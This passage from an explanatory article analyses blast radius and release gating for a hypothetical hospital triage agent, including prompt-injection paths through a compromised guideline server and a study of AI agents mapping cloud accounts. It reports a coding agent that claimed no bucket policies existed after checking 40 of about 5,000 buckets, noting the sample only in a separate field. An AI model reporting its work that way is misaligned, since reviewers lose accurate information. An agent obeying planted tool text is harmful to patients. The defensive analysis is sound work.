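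Counting credentials is a crude way to measure reach. If the hospital replaced a token that can read every patient's record with one that can read only a single patient's, the count would stay the same.

BloodHound, from the security company SpecterOps, starts from identities instead of flaws. It maps how control of one account can lead to control of another, and a 2026 extension adds agents built with some of Microsoft's products. Shamir (2026), in *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise*, explains that an agent may act under a different identity from that of the person using it. For example, an employee with few permissions might use an agent that connects to cloud data with its maker's credentials. The employee's permissions then don't affect what the agent can fetch.

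The problem is worse if the agent is open to the public, because a stranger can then use the maker's access without logging in. The triage agent has a similar weakness, because anyone can describe symptoms to it and it acts with the hospital's tokens. An inventory of vulnerable packages could miss this path, since it requires no software flaw.

Microsoft describes a broader approach in its security product, Defender, which looks for agents with access to sensitive data, agents that direct other agents, and paths to either from the open internet. Defender also examines each agent's combination of tools to assess how exposed the agent is to planted instructions. For an agent with high exposure and high autonomy, it recommends adding human approval.

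For the triage agent, Defender's check of tool combinations comes closest to the text arrows in the graph. The relationships Shamir lists for BloodHound cover identities, ownership, connections and delegation, but not tool text that influences a model. BloodHound adds a relationship only when its developers can confirm it from reliable data, so it leaves out several known ones, including some forms of shared connection. This avoids false paths, but a clean result may only mean that BloodHound doesn't yet model the dangerous connection.

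SpecterOps and Microsoft are describing their own products, and neither gives an error rate. Microsoft's claim that a properly hardened agent "will prevent escalation" is stronger than the experiments support. A hospital considering either tool could test it by adding a few known attack paths to a copy of its system and checking how many the tool finds.

### Four fixes for the triage agent

The fictional hospital's total expected blast radius is 5.61 before any fixes, assuming that a compromised server can always steer the agent. The hospital is considering four fixes, whose effects are also hypothetical.

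| Fix | Change in the calculation | New total |
|---|---|---|
| Patch a severe flaw in the records server | Probability falls from 0.01 to 0.002 | 5.35 |
| Patch a milder flaw in the guideline server | Probability falls from 0.10 to 0.02 | 2.97 |
| Have a separate agent read the guidelines | Guideline server's reach falls from 33 to 6 | 2.91 |
| Limit the records token to reading the current patient's record | Reading falls from 8 to 1, writing from 10 to 0 | 2.72 |
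| The last three together | All of the changes in those three rows | 1.24 |

A team that ranked flaws by severity would patch the records server first and lower the total by only 0.26. Patching the guideline server, whose flaw is milder, lowers it by 2.64. Both servers can reach everything through the agent, but the hospital thinks an attacker is far more likely to compromise the guideline server.

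In the third fix, a separate agent with no other tools reads the guideline server's response. An ordinary program accepts only an urgency level from a fixed list and passes it to the main agent. Text planted in a guideline can no longer reach the main agent, which has access to records and messaging. The guideline server then contributes 0.10 × 6 = 0.60, and the other three still contribute 0.07 × 33 = 2.31.

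Limiting the token reduces the combined weight of the assets from 33 to 16, whichever server the attacker enters through. The database behind the records server has to enforce the limit. If the records server enforced it, an attacker who took over that server could switch the limit off, and the total would be 2.89 instead of 2.72. The weight of 1 assumes a short compromise, because an attacker who stayed for a month could still collect thousands of records, one at a time.

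### Why the order isn't settled

The totals for the three best fixes differ by only 0.25, and small changes in the hospital's guesses change their ranking. The next table shows each total recalculated with one input changed. The calculations assume that the guideline patch always removes four-fifths of the risk of compromise, and they apply the crossing rate to both false guidelines and planted commands.

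| Fix | Original inputs | Guideline server at 15% | Urgency weight of 10 | Crossing rate 25% | Crossing rate 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.61 | 7.26 | 6.29 | 1.74 | 0.53 |
| Records patch | 5.35 | 7.00 | 5.99 | 1.57 | 0.38 |
| Guideline patch | 2.97 | 3.30 | 3.33 | 1.08 | 0.49 |
| Separate agent | 2.91 | 3.21 | 3.59 | 1.07 | 0.49 |
| Limited token | 2.72 | 3.52 | 3.40 | 0.89 | 0.32 |

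Each of the three leading fixes ranks first in at least one column. The separate agent overtakes the limited token once the guideline server's probability rises above about 12%, and the hospital has no evidence to distinguish 12% from 10%. Even the records patch moves to second if the model resists nearly all planted instructions, because most of the remaining risk then comes from the servers' own credentials.

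The order also depends on what the hospital has already fixed. On its own, the separate agent does slightly better than the guideline patch, but once the hospital has limited the token, there is less for the separate agent to protect. Adding it then lowers the total to 1.72, compared with 1.44 for the patch. The hospital should therefore recalculate after each fix instead of working down the original list.

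When scores are this close, it is reasonable to choose by cost. Nagaraja and Bahsi rate the cost of each defence from 1 to 4, based on engineering effort, new infrastructure, upkeep and inconvenience to users. They rate narrowing an API key's permissions 2 and putting a person in the approval path 4. On that scale, the limited token would probably rate 2, and splitting the agent in two would probably rate 3 because it needs redesign and testing.

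Nagaraja and Bahsi also show how controls can be redundant. In their prompt-injection example, once a team has hardened every entry point, adding guardrails and human approval leaves the path's exploitability at 1.62, because the entry-point score now sets the limit. They still see a case for human approval as a last resort. Their exploitability score also doesn't account for logs and alerts, which shorten an attack without making it harder. The triage total doesn't account for them either, so a hospital that relied on it alone would never spend money on detection.

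A patch closes one known hole, and the risk rises again when someone discovers another or the supplier releases a faulty update. Structural limits still apply when that happens. If the guideline server's probability returned to 10%, a hospital that had relied on the patch alone would be back at 5.61, while one that had made all three changes would go from 1.24 to 1.72.

A limited token protects against undiscovered flaws, but its limits can loosen over time. A developer who needs a second patient's record for a new feature may widen the token's access and never narrow it again. The hospital can detect that change in its own settings, but it may not hear about a new flaw in a supplier's server until after an attack.

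None of the four fixes stops a false urgency level. "Routine" has to be on the fixed list, so a compromised guideline server can still return it for a patient with signs of sepsis, and the program will accept it. After the three leading fixes, the urgency level accounts for 0.54 of the remaining 1.24, or 44%, up from 18% before any fixes. Reducing that share requires an independent check of the triage decision.

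### A release procedure

The same steps would work for most agents:

1. **Make an inventory.** List the servers, packages, data stores, credentials and hosting companies, along with every outside source that can put text in front of the model. Record what each credential permits, not what somebody intended it for.
2. **Draw the map.** Add arrows for loading, credentials, calls and text, then search from every component and every outside source. Pillar Security's *Insufficient Understanding of Agent Reachable Graph* gives the example of an invoice agent that could reach a personnel database through a shared MCP server, a connection that nobody had mapped.
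3. **Test the worst paths.** Attack a copy of the system that contains synthetic data, vary the wording and repeat each attempt. Include the paths with the highest scores and any that end in irreversible harm, however unlikely they seem.
4. **Fix.** Look first for a change that blocks several bad paths at once, as a cut set does.
5. **Retest.** Repeat the attacks and the agent's ordinary tasks. In Hao and Tan's tests, repaired servers passed a code check and still let some attacks through, and Muruaga's gateway made agents complete fewer tasks.
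6. **Record what remains.** For each risk the organisation accepts, write down the reason, the evidence, a review date and a named owner with the authority to stop the release.
7. **Repeat after changes.** A new tool, permission, tool description, model or framework can change what an attacker reaches or how often an attack works.

The agent-bom software can do part of this by checking each proposed code change and rescanning every week for newly published flaws. It can't complete the record of accepted risks because, according to its *AI-BOM coverage map*, it doesn't yet have fields for the owner of an asset or of an exception. The same document cautions that build evidence doesn't prove what is running after release, and that a file scan can't show whether a tool call took place. The hospital would need logs from the running system to show that.

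The seventh step is the easiest to neglect, because a check that runs only when the hospital changes its code would miss a new tool description on a remote server. The host should compare each description with the approved copy whenever it connects, and stop using the tool if the two differ.

### What should block a release

agent-bom's sample settings for automated checks use a severity threshold of "high" and fail the check if a flaw is on CISA's list. For the triage agent, a gate with only those settings would stop the release over the severe flaw in the records server. It would let the milder flaw in the guideline server through, along with the over-broad token. The severe flaw is still worth patching, particularly if attackers are already using it, but the gate also needs conditions based on reach.

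The evidence so far supports blocking a release in any of these situations:

- Text from an outsider can lead to irreversible or life-threatening harm without an independent decision on the way.
- One agent has the full lethal trifecta, including private data about many people, with no limit enforced outside the model.
- A server gives callers without a login access to private data or powerful actions.
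- A component within an attacker's reach has a flaw on CISA's list, and the team has neither patched nor isolated it.
- Nobody can say what a credential permits or who operates a component.
- A serious remaining risk has no owner.

These conditions don't depend on the total. The second would block the original triage agent even if the hospital put the chance of compromise at 1%, because the token opens every patient's record and the agent can send messages. Limiting the token would address the "many people" part of that condition. The first condition would still block the release after all three leading fixes, because a false guideline could delay treatment for sepsis. The hospital would have to add an independent check of the urgency level or restrict the agent to booking appointments for patients a nurse has already assessed.

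Strict release conditions also have drawbacks. If every release fails, staff may start approving exceptions by habit, much as users learn to click through approval prompts. Delay can harm patients if the agent would have shortened a dangerous queue. A hospital can reduce both risks by releasing a narrower version, for example one that collects symptoms for a nurse and has no access to records.

### Whether the map can be trusted

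These decisions depend on a complete map of what each tool or server can reach. A person can draw one for an agent with four servers, but each server may be in a cloud account with thousands of other resources. Teams increasingly ask AI agents to explore such accounts.

Goldberg, Engelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!*, tested how well that works in a company's live, multi-account Amazon cloud environment, which held no production customer data. All six authors work at Sola Security, whose product, the Sola Security Brain, was one of the three systems tested. It builds a map of the environment in advance and queries that map with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other two were the coding agents Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Astra. Both had read-only access and had to explore the environment afresh for each question.

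The three systems answered the same 28 questions, such as which storage is public and which identities would give an attacker the widest reach. An AI agent had drafted the questions from data in the environment, and a security practitioner had removed the unsuitable ones. There was no answer key. Language models broke each answer into factual claims, pooled the claims from all three, hid which system had made them, and weighted them by importance for security. A system's coverage was its weighted share of the pool, counting only claims that passed a check against the evidence.

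| Questions | Sola Security Brain | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 28 | 0.549 | 0.340 | 0.281 |
| Four on blast radius | 0.600 | 0.278 | 0.288 |
| "Rank my resources by blast radius" | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| How far the most exposed resource reaches | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Which secrets a compromised workload exposes | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

The prebuilt map helped most on questions that required looking at everything. It gave almost no advantage in finding the secrets a compromised workload exposes, which is also a question about reach. Goldberg and colleagues explain that their map didn't yet contain that relationship.

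One wrong answer from Claude Code is more alarming than the averages. When asked which roles could read the company's storage buckets, it reported that no bucket policies existed. It had sampled only 40 of roughly 5,000 buckets. In fact, 65 buckets had a policy that grants read access to anyone, although other settings may have blocked that access. Claude Code disclosed the sample size, but in a separate field below the answer. Goldberg and colleagues saw the same pattern in both coding agents but didn't measure how often it happened.

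The test may not measure the size of the gap accurately. Findings that all three systems missed don't lower any system's score, and a system that reports many important findings enlarges the pool, which lowers the other systems' scores. The systems also used different models, though the coding agents had the more expensive ones. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison would be fairer if the coding agents had security instructions and extra tools, and that it would be better to score the systems against an independent list of correct findings. They expect the gap to grow in companies that use several cloud providers, but this is untested.

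The example of the 5,000 buckets doesn't depend on the scoring, and it suggests a rule for release reviews. The person or tool that draws the map should state how many items exist and how many were examined, in the same sentence as the finding. A reviewer who reads "No public buckets among the 40 checked, out of 5,000" knows to keep looking. The review should treat any unexamined area as unknown and, if it could hold private data, as reachable.

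Even the best system covered only 55% of a pool that included its own answers, so the results are no reason to buy this product. A company that relied on only one of the three systems could release an agent with a serious path missing from the map.

### False precision

A sceptic could object that the triage totals are guesses multiplied by guesses. Figures like 2.72 and 2.91 look like measurements, and a manager who reads that the total fell from 5.61 to 1.24 may conclude that the agent is 78% safer, which the hospital has no data to support.

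The objection is right about the decimals. But a hospital that refuses to estimate anything still has to choose what to fix first, and it will probably choose by severity score or by whoever argues most forcefully. Those methods also rely on assumptions about likelihood and harm, which are harder to challenge because they are less visible. In the triage example, the calculation exposed a specific disagreement worth discussing, about whether an outside guideline server is more likely to be compromised than the hospital's own.

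Ranges keep that benefit without the false precision. Suppose the hospital puts the guideline server's probability between 5% and 15% and keeps its other guesses fixed. The total without fixes is then about 4.0 to 7.3. It falls to 2.6 to 3.3 with the guideline patch, 2.6 to 3.2 with the separate agent, and 1.9 to 3.5 with the limited token. These ranges overlap, so the hospital can't justify a strict ranking of the three fixes. Applying all three gives 1.2 to 1.3, well below any of them alone. That range is too narrow to take literally, because the probabilities for the other three servers stay fixed, but it supports doing all three.

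OWASP is also developing decision trees, alongside its numerical score, that lead from a few questions about a flaw to a recommended action. Somebody still has to decide what counts as serious, but users of a tree have no reason to compare nearly equal scores such as 9.4 and 9.7.

Even a careful ranking can't show that an agent is safe enough to release. The best of several designs may still expose every patient's record, and a design near the bottom may be acceptable if all the others are nearly harmless. The hospital can use the ranges to decide what to work on over the next month, but it should use the blocking conditions to decide whether to release the agent to patients.
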